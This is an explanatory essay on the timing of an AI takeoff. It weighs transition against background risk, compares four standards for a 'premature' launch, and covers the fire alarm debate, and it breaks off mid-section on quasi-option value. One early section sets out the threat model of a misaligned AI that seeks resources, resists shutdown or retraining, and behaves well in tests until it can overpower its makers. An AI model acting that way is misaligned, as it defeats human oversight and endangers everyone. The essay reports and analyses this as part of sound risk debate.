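# Can anyone tell when an AI takeoff would come too early, and is waiting for full understanding itself a danger?

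## AI takeoff and the dispute over waiting

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build the first superintelligence, and people who study the possible consequences disagree about whether and when anyone should. Some hold that no one should build it before understanding how to make it safe. Others reply that nobody will be able to tell when they have that understanding, that superintelligence might protect humanity from other dangers, and that humanity could still go extinct during a long wait.

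### Fast and slow takeoff

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) distinguishes between slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, AI goes very gradually from below human intelligence to human and then superhuman intelligence. In a fast takeoff, progress reaches a critical mass somewhere around the human level and then accelerates rapidly and unpredictably. Older texts call this a hard takeoff. People who expect one usually argue that once AI can do AI research, better AI will produce better research, which will produce better AI.

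In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) described two opposing pressures that would determine whether that loop runs away. Each improvement makes AI better at finding further improvements, but the easiest ones are found first, so the remaining ones are harder. The researchers expected progress to accelerate, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck and that whoever wrote the right program would already have enough hardware to run many copies at high speed. That view was reasonable in 2010 but looks weaker now that much of developers' progress comes from using more computing power.

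Another argument for a fast takeoff appears in *The Problem*, a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human player after three days of training. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay long near the level of the best human scientists. Go is a convenient example, though, since chess programs were beating amateurs some thirty years before one beat the world champion in a match, in 1997.

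The difference matters because a slow takeoff would give researchers years to study systems close to human ability and fix the problems they found. A fast one might be over before anyone had worked out adequate safety measures.

Much of the theory simplifies further by treating the launch of a superintelligence as a single moment. Bostrom (2026) does this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but acknowledges that there may instead be a long series of advances and deployments by many actors. He expects his reasoning to carry over to that messier case. That may be right, but without a single launch, there is no obvious moment at which to ask whether it is too early to launch.

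### How a misaligned superintelligence could cause extinction

An AI is aligned when its makers and humanity could accept its aims and conduct, and misaligned otherwise. MIRI divides the technical problem of alignment into two parts. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a goal that would stay harmless even if a very capable system pursued it as far as possible. Inner alignment is the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers this the more basic difficulty because developers have no method for installing a particular goal or checking that it is there.

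The argument that misaligned AI could lead to human extinction starts with commercial incentives. Companies want AI that can finish long projects, so they train systems to keep pursuing a result despite obstacles. Training rewards behaviour, whatever inner goal produced it, so a system may end up with a goal that nobody chose. Almost any goal would give it reason to acquire more energy and materials, stay switched on, and prevent anyone from changing the goal. People are an obstacle because they can shut the system down, retrain it or build a rival, and they live on resources that it could use for other things. If the system is far better than people at science and strategy, it wins the conflict, and people die because they were in the way or because the Earth no longer supports them.

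The argument requires only that the AI reliably pushes the world towards some outcome. It doesn't require malice, feelings or humanlike desires. MIRI supports the step about unchosen goals by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more offspring, yet humans ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. The comparison makes the step plausible but doesn't establish it, because developers can inspect and correct a system during training in ways that have no counterpart in natural selection.

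The most contested point is whether safe tests can show how an AI will act once it can overpower its makers. Every safe test takes place before it has that power, and a misaligned system might behave well until then because bad behaviour would get it shut down or retrained. MIRI concludes that people will have to get the decisive trial right the first time, with no chance to learn from failure. Critics can accept that an AI's situation changes once it has that power and still reject this conclusion, because a method that keeps weaker systems honest might also work on stronger ones. Showing that it would fail requires an argument about the specific differences. A slow takeoff would provide many more near-human systems on which to test whether the method keeps working.

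Estimates of the danger vary widely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, has given 10 per cent within twenty years as a reasonable figure for governments to work with, but said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50 per cent. Jan Leike, who led an alignment team at OpenAI, put it between 10 and 90 per cent in 2023. These are all personal judgements, and there is no record of past launches to check them against.

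An AI takeoff can come too early because capability and safety can advance separately. Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that a hard takeoff becomes possible when a system has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, and that neither condition is linked to how much work anyone has done to make the system benevolent.

### Transition risk and background risk

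Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might cure the patient or kill him. Without it, he has a small chance of dying each day, and that risk accumulates if he waits for a better surgeon. Bostrom uses this comparison to replace an older one, in which building superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette. The older comparison leaves out the danger of waiting, because a person who refuses to play roulette is safe.

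The chance of dying in the operation corresponds to transition risk, the one-off chance that launching superintelligence ends in catastrophe. The illness corresponds to background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything else while superintelligence does not exist. Some writers call this state risk, because it lasts as long as the world stays in a certain state. According to a note in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom drew the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, where he called the one-off kind "step risk", and the term "transition risk" comes from the philosopher Toby Ord.

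An example with invented figures shows how the background risk trades off against the transition risk. Suppose the background risk is one in a thousand per year, or about 9.5 per cent over a century, and that a successful launch would end it. If a launch today would carry a transition risk of 10 per cent, waiting a century improves the odds of survival only if it cuts that risk to about half a per cent. If a launch today would carry a risk of 50 per cent, the same wait improves the odds if it cuts the risk below about 45 per cent. So two people who agree about the dangers of waiting can still disagree about whether to wait, because they estimate the risk of launching today differently.

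The comparison with surgery has its limits. A surgeon can quote a death rate from earlier patients, but there have been no earlier launches. A launch would also impose the risk on everyone, including people who would have refused it, whereas a patient can decide for himself.

It is also unclear who the patient is. If the patient is a person alive today, the illness includes ordinary ageing and disease, and Bostrom notes that some 170,000 people die every day. If the patient is humanity, those deaths don't threaten its survival, and the illness consists of dangers such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. The choice depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, only people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. The impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting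 view throughout. When he posted it on a discussion forum, he warned readers that he had left the impersonal analysis for later work "which might never get done", and that working out the best timing all things considered would require it.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction means that no humans are left. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. MIRI describes existential risk just as broadly, as "the risk of human extinction or similarly bad outcomes". A war that killed half the world's people would be neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as an existential catastrophe even with eight billion people still alive.

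The phrase "everyone dies" means different things to the two sides of the argument over waiting. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, use it to mean extinction. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", by which he means that each person now living will die of something, while their children and grandchildren may carry on. His retort therefore doesn't support the idea that waiting leads to extinction.

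However, a delay might cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. Bostrom thinks a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or that the apparatus enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. Almost anyone would consider lasting totalitarian rule a catastrophe. A permanent ban would be one only if most of what humanity could hope for depends on superintelligence, and many people who favour a ban would deny that.

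### The dispute from 1965 to 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would set off an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 of a coming technological Singularity, a name many later authors use for the arrival of superintelligence. Bill Joy called in 2000 for worldwide restrictions on such technologies. Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise accepted delaying a takeoff temporarily while the programmers caught up, but rejected delaying it permanently. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a limited AI that would delay the Singularity, and returned to the idea in a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and Ord's *The Precipice* in 2020. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty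 with no end date. Bostrom's paper on timing was out by mid-February 2026, when Clark (2026) summarised it in his newsletter (*Import AI 445*). The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent.

### Three separate claims

The reply to those who would wait for understanding contains three claims, which often travel together:

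- **The judgement claim:** nobody can reliably judge that a takeoff is premature, that is, too early by some stated standard.
- **The best-chance claim:** superintelligence may be humanity's best chance of survival even so.
- **The waiting claim:** waiting until people fully understand superintelligence could itself end in extinction.

None of these claims implies another. MIRI comes close to holding only the judgement claim. It sees no reliable way to spot early warning signs in today's systems and thinks the point of no return is hard to predict, so it concludes that everyone should stop. But it does not accept that the judgement claim will always hold. It would lift the halt once there was a scientific consensus that building superintelligence would not destroy humanity, and such a consensus would be worth little if nobody could ever judge the matter.

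Someone else might accept only the best-chance claim, believing that over the very long run nothing would protect humanity as well as an aligned superintelligence. She expects that good tests will one day show whether a system is safe, and she thinks the background risk is low enough for humanity to survive until then. She therefore favours building superintelligence eventually but sees no reason to hurry.

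A third person accepts the waiting claim because he fears that a long wait would end in a nuclear war or an engineered plague that left no survivors. But he thinks superintelligence is more dangerous than either, and he trusts experts to recognise a system that is plainly unready. He would delay AI and spend heavily on preventing wars and plagues.

The best-chance claim and the waiting claim share some evidence, since a high background risk would support both. But if the transition risk is even higher, only the waiting claim is true, because waiting is dangerous but launching is more dangerous.

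Bostrom's own case for moving fairly soon does not depend on the judgement claim or the waiting claim. His models allow for safety tests that provide some information, and the harm from delay in them is mostly ordinary deaths from age and disease. His case concerns the survival of people now alive rather than the survival of humanity.

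## What "premature" can mean

Almost everyone in this dispute opposes launching a superintelligence too early. They disagree about what would make a launch too early, and between them they use four standards:

- **Threshold:** a launch is premature if the transition risk is above a fixed tolerable level.
- **Comparative:** a launch is premature if waiting longer would raise the overall chance of a good outcome, after allowing for the background risk that builds up during the wait.
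- **Evidential:** a launch is premature if nobody has a justified safety case for it, whatever the true risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
- **Consent:** a launch is premature without both scientific agreement and public approval.

Once a system exists, it will either behave acceptably or it won't, so a risk estimate of 10 per cent partly expresses ignorance about which. Here, "true risk" means the share of launches that would end in catastrophe if people could repeat the launch many times with systems built and tested in the same way. Nobody can run that experiment, but the definition means an estimate can be wrong.

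### Who uses which standard

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. Scher and colleagues use the threshold standard when they call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. They point out that people in nuclear power and other fields take strict measures against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi wants the risk to be very low, though not zero, before anyone goes ahead. Neither gives a figure at which they would allow a launch, so it is unclear whether Scher and colleagues would accept a 1 per cent risk.

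Bostrom asks which launch date would give people now alive the best prospects. He finds that very slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch sooner, because people go on dying during the wait and get little in return. Very fast progress also favours an early launch, since the risk soon falls far enough. The longest waits are best when progress is between these extremes. The best date also differs from person to person. Someone old or ill loses more by waiting than someone young and healthy, so the same date could be premature for one and overdue for the other.

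Scher and colleagues also use the comparative standard. They advise world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. They expect that leaders may have to compare the danger of a secret project with the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. A leader who made that comparison might approve a launch that a strict limit on risk would rule out.

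Other industries already use the evidential standard. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Shapira hosted a debate between Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. Tegmark wants AI companies to follow rules like those for drug companies. A company would quantify the possible harms of its system, and independent experts with no financial stake would decide whether its case was good enough. Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects, would not have sold it either if they had known. The evidential standard is meant for cases like this, where harm is unintended and nobody has properly checked for it.

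Tegmark's version still contains a threshold, because a safety case has to show that a system is safe *enough*, and somebody must choose how much risk is acceptable. He cited nuclear reactors, for which he said the law requires a calculated risk of meltdown below one in 10,000 years. But a system can meet one standard and fail the other. A harmless system with no safety case fails only the evidential standard, and a dangerous system fails only the threshold standard if its safety case is well supported but mistaken.

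### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known appeal to consent is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. It came out on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg reported it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once the public strongly supported going ahead and scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably". By July 2026 the Statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected.

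The condition about scientists mixes consent with evidence, because scientists must agree on a claim about safety that only evidence could justify. Agreement and a sound safety case usually go together, but scientists might agree because they share a mistake, and one laboratory might have a sound case that most of the field has yet to accept. The wording "will be done" also makes the condition stronger than "can be done" would, because a scientist who trusted a method but distrusted the company using it could not honestly join the consensus.

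In *The Problem*, MIRI uses the weaker wording that nobody should build superintelligence until, at minimum, "a scientific consensus exists that we can do so without destroying ourselves". This also mixes evidence with agreement, but the agreement is only among scientists, and the essay has no condition about public approval. Later in the essay, MIRI wants the halt to last until superintelligence "can be made alignable", and on its website it wants AI development to stop until the alignment problem "has been solved". Both are conditions about the technology itself. Researchers might solve the problem years before their colleagues accepted the solution, or a consensus might form around a solution that doesn't work.

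People who signed the same Statement also hold different standards. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes several of them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI scientists, wants systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", which rules out any tolerable level of risk. Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, describes the Statement as a proposal to require "adequate safety measures", a standard that leaves plenty of room for some risk.

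### Who would certify the consensus

The Statement doesn't specify who would decide whether a consensus existed. Tegmark told Shapira that the vagueness was deliberate. He argued that people agreed child pornography should be illegal before lawyers settled exactly who counted as a child, and that a widely shared wish to restrain superintelligence could likewise get policymakers to work out the details.

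Ball's objections concern those details. A law would have to define superintelligence, and he expects any definition to cover useful, harmless systems too, such as one that solved the great open problems of mathematics. He also thinks researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one. Allowing only an approved group to do that would give the group a monopoly, possibly a worldwide one, which he also considers dangerous.

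Tegmark responded to the point about definitions that a law could list unacceptable harms and make companies show that their systems wouldn't cause them. Ball objected that this kind of licensing would require companies to prove a negative. American aviation regulators ask for evidence that a plane's parts meet particular standards, not proof that it will never crash, and Ball doubts that anyone could write equivalent standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark's proposal also doesn't address the point about building. If scientists need a nearly finished superintelligence before they can agree, nobody can meet the condition for lifting the ban while it is in force, unless it exempts some research. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their halt, which is close to the arrangement that Ball fears.

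Ball worries less about experts than about who else might join them. He told Shapira that if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he wouldn't worry about the result, though he would oppose the law for other reasons. But he expects a panel of union representatives and other interested groups to block good systems for fear of job losses. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had opposed ever building superintelligence, and that the "until proven safe" part bothered him. The Statement's wording refers to consensus rather than proof. In thezvi's view, nobody can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

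MIRI has its own doubts about possible certifiers. It thinks the field has too few people who could tell a workable alignment plan from a fatal one, and that anyone trying to identify them would meet candidates with strong incentives to lie. This is a problem for MIRI's own position, because it would rely on a scientific consensus to lift the halt. MIRI would probably answer that the field must improve first, which it thinks could easily take several generations of researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest that certifiers use a several-year record of alignment researchers solving the problems they set out to solve, which would be firmer evidence than opinion.

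### Four hard cases

The standards agree about easy cases, such as an untested system that most experts consider lethal. The invented cases below separate them.

| Case | Threshold | Comparative | Evidential | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reckless launch turns out well | Depends on the true risk | Depends on whether waiting would have helped | Premature | Premature |
| Risk is 10 per cent and safety has stopped improving | Premature if the limit is lower | Not premature | Premature unless 10 per cent counts as safe enough | Depends on whether scientists and the public accept 10 per cent |
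| Takeoff is gradual, with no launch | Each step may pass while the total fails | Applies to each step | Each step needs its own safety case | No obvious moment to ask |
| Experts rightly approve, most people reject | Not premature | Not premature | Not premature | Premature |

### A reckless launch that turns out well

Suppose a company launches a superintelligence without testing it or asking anyone, and the system cures most diseases and harms nobody. The launch was still premature by the evidential and consent standards. The good outcome doesn't settle whether it was premature by the other two, which depend on how high the true risk was and whether a delay would have improved the odds.

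A launch can be premature even if it goes well, because a bad decision can have a good outcome. Driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely. Similarly, a surgeon may have been right to perform an operation with a 1 per cent death rate even if the patient died. All four standards apply to the decision, so people can use them before they know the outcome.

The outcome provides some evidence about the decision. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the true risk was 1 per cent and that it was 50 per cent. After a successful launch, she should put the chance that it was 1 per cent at about two thirds, which leaves about one chance in three that it was 50 per cent. If the launch had killed everyone, nobody would have been left to learn from it.

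### Ten per cent risk and no further progress

Suppose the transition risk is 10 per cent, the background risk is 1 per cent a year, and safety has stopped improving. If the tolerable level is below 10 per cent, the launch is premature by the threshold standard now and in every later year, so the standard permanently bans the launch instead of delaying it.

The launch isn't premature by the comparative standard. Launching today gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving, while launching in ten years gives it about 81 per cent, because it must first survive the decade and the launch will be no safer. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that progress has stopped. If another year of research could cut the transition risk from 10 per cent to 9, waiting that year would be just worth it.

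Someone who prefers the threshold standard could object that people should try to lower both risks, by restarting the research or working to prevent wars and pandemics, instead of treating them as fixed. They should, but if both efforts fail, she still has to choose between keeping to her limit and taking the option with better odds.

Whether a takeoff is premature on the evidence depends on how much risk counts as safe enough. A company could have excellent evidence that the risk is exactly 10 per cent, but its safety case would still fail if the limit were 1 per cent. The public could knowingly consent to a 10 per cent risk, as some heart patients do, but the Statement would also require scientists to describe a launch with that chance of catastrophe as safe.

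### A takeoff with no launch

Superintelligence might arrive gradually rather than in a single launch. Companies could release a long series of slightly better systems and give each one a little more responsibility, until superintelligence runs much of the economy without anyone having decided that it should.

A limit on the risk of each release would then be a poor safeguard. Suppose companies release fifty systems, each with an independent 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Every release meets a limit of 1 per cent, yet the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 22 per cent. The limit would have to apply to the whole series, and nobody would know in advance how many releases there would be.

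The comparative standard adapts more easily, since people can ask whether delaying each release would help. But the systems already in use would be adding to the yearly danger, so it would be hard to separate transition risk from background risk.

The evidential standard would require a separate safety case for each release, much as Tegmark proposes. Small steps would help because each system would resemble an earlier one that people had already watched in use. But they would help only if that experience carries over to the first system able to overpower people, and MIRI expects that it won't.

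It is also unclear when anyone would ask for the public's consent. MIRI expects shutting AI down to cost more and more as economies become more entangled with it, so refusal might already be very expensive by the time most people saw where the series was heading.

Scher and colleagues avoid the problem of the missing launch by drawing their line at training. Their treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that size. They want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system, since controlling how people use one would take more intrusive measures. Inspectors could check whether a run stays under the limit, but the limit is based on computing rather than danger. The researchers admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set the limit low enough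 to rule out training some models that already exist. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If research continued, a run at the limit would therefore produce a more capable system each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research as well.

### Experts approve and most people reject

Suppose the true risk from a system is tiny, waiting would gain nothing, and nearly all the relevant scientists agree, on good evidence, that it is safe. If most people still don't want anyone to launch it, the launch is premature only by the consent standard.

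"Premature" may be the wrong word for this objection, because some people's reasons have little to do with timing. Tegmark told Shapira that early signatories had very different motives. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, worried about losing control of the technology. Others, including the political strategist Steve Bannon, feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders saw a threat to human dignity. Better safety research might satisfy Mullen, but it wouldn't address the others' concerns, and they might oppose a launch at any date.

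It is also unclear whose approval counts. The Institute's poll, which Hardin reported, covered only Americans. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark's claim that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence appears to count everyone outside that 5 per cent, whatever else they answered. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, calls for a global consensus because everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

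A company might also win the public's approval through salesmanship. In an exchange that thezvi quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing at the company that it needed to sell the public on human-level AI or people would not let it go ahead. Approval won that way would meet the Statement's wording but perhaps not its purpose.

### How much a judge needs to know

The comparative standard is the hardest to apply. A judge has to know today's transition risk, how quickly more work would reduce it, and the background risk over the same period, and has to decide whose interests count. A small error about any of these can reverse the verdict. The threshold standard requires only today's transition risk and a limit, but there are no past launches from which to estimate that risk.

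The evidential standard is easier to apply when rejecting a launch than when approving one. If a company has produced no safety case, or has tested only a much weaker system, a judge can tell that the launch is premature even if she has no idea of the true risk. To approve a launch, she must be confident about how an untried system will behave once it can overpower people, which may be as hard as estimating the risk directly.

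Consent is the easiest standard for an official to apply, since she only has to survey scientists and count votes. The difficult judgement is left to the scientists, who must each decide whether the launch would be safe before joining a consensus. They can't settle that by counting their colleagues' opinions.

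## The argument that nobody can judge when a takeoff is premature

A scientist who joined such a consensus would be judging an event that nobody has ever seen. Some people doubt that she, or anyone else, could judge it well enough for others to rely on her. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a takeoff premature, a judge needs an estimate of the transition risk before the launch.
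2. A launch has no precedent, and nobody can rehearse it.
3. Results from weaker systems may not carry over to much stronger ones.
4. No agreed sign will warn people that the danger is close.
5. So a call of "premature" has no authority.

### Whether a verdict needs an estimate

Someone who says a launch would come too early seems to be saying that the danger is too high now, or that it will be lower later. Both are claims about the size of the transition risk, so if she has no idea of its size, she appears to be guessing.

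But an official who applies the evidential standard can reject a launch without such an estimate if the company has no safety case. The company could reply that launching might still give humanity the best odds, even if its evidence is flawed. She would need some view of the risk to answer that. The premise therefore fails for the evidential and consent standards but holds for the comparative standard, which matters most to people who fear a long wait.

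### Estimating the risk of something new

There are no past launches to count, and a fully realistic rehearsal would itself be a launch. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks, which have known probabilities, from uncertain outcomes, which people can describe but can't assign probabilities to. *‘We simply do not know’*, a paper on this kind of uncertainty, mentions AI as something people may have in mind. It also discusses a worse condition, ignorance, in which people can't even list the harms they face.

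Engineers estimate the risk of things that have never happened. Before a new type of reactor is built, they can combine the failure rates of its pumps, valves and operators into a rough chance of meltdown. This works less well for a superintelligence, because nobody has failure rates for its parts. Unlike a pump, an AI might also work better when an inspector is watching. Still, someone judging a takeoff can list the steps that would have to go wrong and check which of them she has evidence about. The lack of a precedent makes her estimate rough but not worthless.

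### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Developers can study weaker systems, but MIRI distrusts the results because no weaker system has been in a position to overpower its makers. A stronger system might also find strategies that a weaker one would miss and be better at telling a test from real use.

The premise is only that results *may* not carry over, so they still deserve some weight. Bad results can also deserve more weight than good ones, so a test that is too weak to show that a system is ready may still show that it isn't. Suppose a judge thinks a training method is as likely to be sound as unsound. If it is sound, systems pass her test 95 per cent of the time. If it is unsound, they still pass 60 per cent of the time, because many misaligned systems behave well while they are weak. A pass should raise her confidence in the method only from 50 per cent to about 61, but a failure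 should cut it to about 11.

Some failures would disappear as systems improved. For example, a weak system may give dangerous advice because it misunderstood a question that a stronger one might understand. Anyone judging whether a takeoff is premature would have to separate such mistakes from signs that a system has bad goals, such as hiding what it is doing.

### The fire alarm debate

The premise about warning signs comes from Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human ability across most kinds of work. Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored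 the smoke. Of eight groups with three students and no actors, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

Yudkowsky thought each student tried to look calm while checking the others, who were also trying to look calm. He thought a fire alarm solves this problem even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke. Everyone hears it and knows the others have heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would have the same effect for AI.

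One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked these cases with hindsight, so they don't show how often experts make such mistakes.

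Another reason was that people can always explain a milestone away. The first impressive tasks machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Yudkowsky argued that when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mainly learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought.

Events since 2017 fit his prediction fairly well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. Machines have since managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

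Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms seldom work as Yudkowsky described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily obeyed a person in a vest who told them to go. Grace guesses that alarms help largely by waking people and, in places such as schools and dormitories, by signaling that someone in authority expects them to leave.

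She also doubts that people need a single alarm before they act. Concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. Some scientists were already worried about the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976, and several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the Asilomar conference despite opposition from colleagues.

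Grace accepts that fear of looking frightened slows this process and that it may not be good enough for AI. Her examples are most reassuring if takeoff is slow. People had years to argue about the ozone layer while scientists measured the damage, but a fast takeoff might leave no time for that.

In her reply, Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Before any fire, someone decides how much smoke should set off the alarm and what everyone should do when it sounds. Grace suggests, not very seriously, that when AI companies reach a certain future model, alarms should blare from every building until the authorities have checked that it is safe. Scher and colleagues' limit on training runs is a serious proposal of a similar kind. But people can set an alarm badly. If a university ordered its researchers to drop everything and work on AI risk from time to time, Grace would not expect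 the timing of those orders to track the danger any better than random people's guesses.

The lack of an alarm for AGI also supports only part of the unreliability argument, because people can know that they aren't ready for AGI without knowing when it will arrive. Yudkowsky was asking whether people would agree that AGI was near, and he was confident that they weren't ready for it.

### What "no authority" could mean

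A verdict may lack authority because it is poorly supported or because nobody has to obey it, and the premises concern only how well it is supported. The person in the vest had no special knowledge of fire but still got people to leave, and a legislature could give an agency the power to refuse launches. People might then have to obey the agency even if they doubted its judgement. How much they should doubt it depends on how precise its judgement has to be.

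### Coarse judgement

A judge who can't estimate the transition risk precisely might still be able to tell a terrible risk from a modest one, and sometimes that would be enough to decide whether to wait. Suppose the background risk is one in a thousand a year, and twenty years of research would cut the transition risk by a quarter. Waiting those twenty years improves humanity's chance of survival if today's transition risk is above about 7.5 per cent. A judge who can't tell 10 per cent from 20 would still get the right answer, because both figures are above that threshold, but one who can't tell 5 per cent from 10 might get it wrong.

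People disagree even about these broad categories. MIRI's leaders put the danger above 90 per cent, while Leike's range starts at 10 per cent. Both figures favour waiting in this example, but they come from people who work on the dangers of AI. A sceptic who put the risk at 1 per cent would see no reason to wait.

Coarse judgement also becomes less useful as safety improves. Someone who can only distinguish terrible risks from modest ones can rule out an obviously reckless launch, but can't tell when to stop waiting once the risk is close to the acceptable level.

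### The direction of change

Researchers might be able to tell that the transition risk is falling without knowing how high it is, just as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy still shows whether its owner is losing weight. They could check whether they had fixed a known weakness, or whether a method that worked on last year's systems also worked on this year's.

Under the comparative standard, waiting another year improves humanity's odds if it cuts the transition risk by at least as much as that year's background risk. If the background risk is one in a thousand, the transition risk needs to fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. A judge who saw steady improvement and knew that the background risk was low could recommend waiting another year without a good estimate of today's transition risk.

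However, the scale's error may change from year to year. Next year's system will probably be more capable than this year's, so the risk could rise even while safety methods improve. Test results might improve because a system's aims have improved, or because it has become better at recognising tests. Progress can also stall just before a breakthrough, and a judge who stopped waiting when it stalled would launch too early.

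### Ignorance on both sides

If even these rough judgements fail, nobody can know whether a takeoff is premature. So a company that dismisses warnings because the risk is unknowable can't also claim that its launch is reasonably safe.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about forecasts. At a conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He concluded that people who found it so hard to predict the next two years had little basis for confidence about the next ten.

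The two verdicts aren't necessarily equally likely just because neither has good support. If ignorance made every outcome equally likely, people could change the probability of catastrophe by listing the outcomes differently. Catastrophe would have a probability of a half if they listed only catastrophe and success, but two thirds if they split catastrophe into extinction and permanent tyranny.

A company might also argue that it should be allowed to proceed when nobody can judge the danger, because people are normally free to act until someone shows that they would harm others. Critics can reply that drug companies have to show that their products are safe first, and that Tegmark wants similar rules for AI. Ignorance about the danger doesn't settle which rule should apply to superintelligence. To choose, people have to consider how much harm would come from wrongly allowing it or wrongly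 delaying it, and whether anyone could undo that harm.

### The value of waiting for information

People who decide to wait can change their minds next year, but they may be unable to undo a launch. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a way to account for this difference. Economists call it quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

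Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe a simple two-period model. A developer can build on a piece of land now or later, but construction is irreversible. Building now brings a known profit in the first period. In the second period, the building will bring either a gain or a loss, and a developer who has waited learns which before deciding whether to build.

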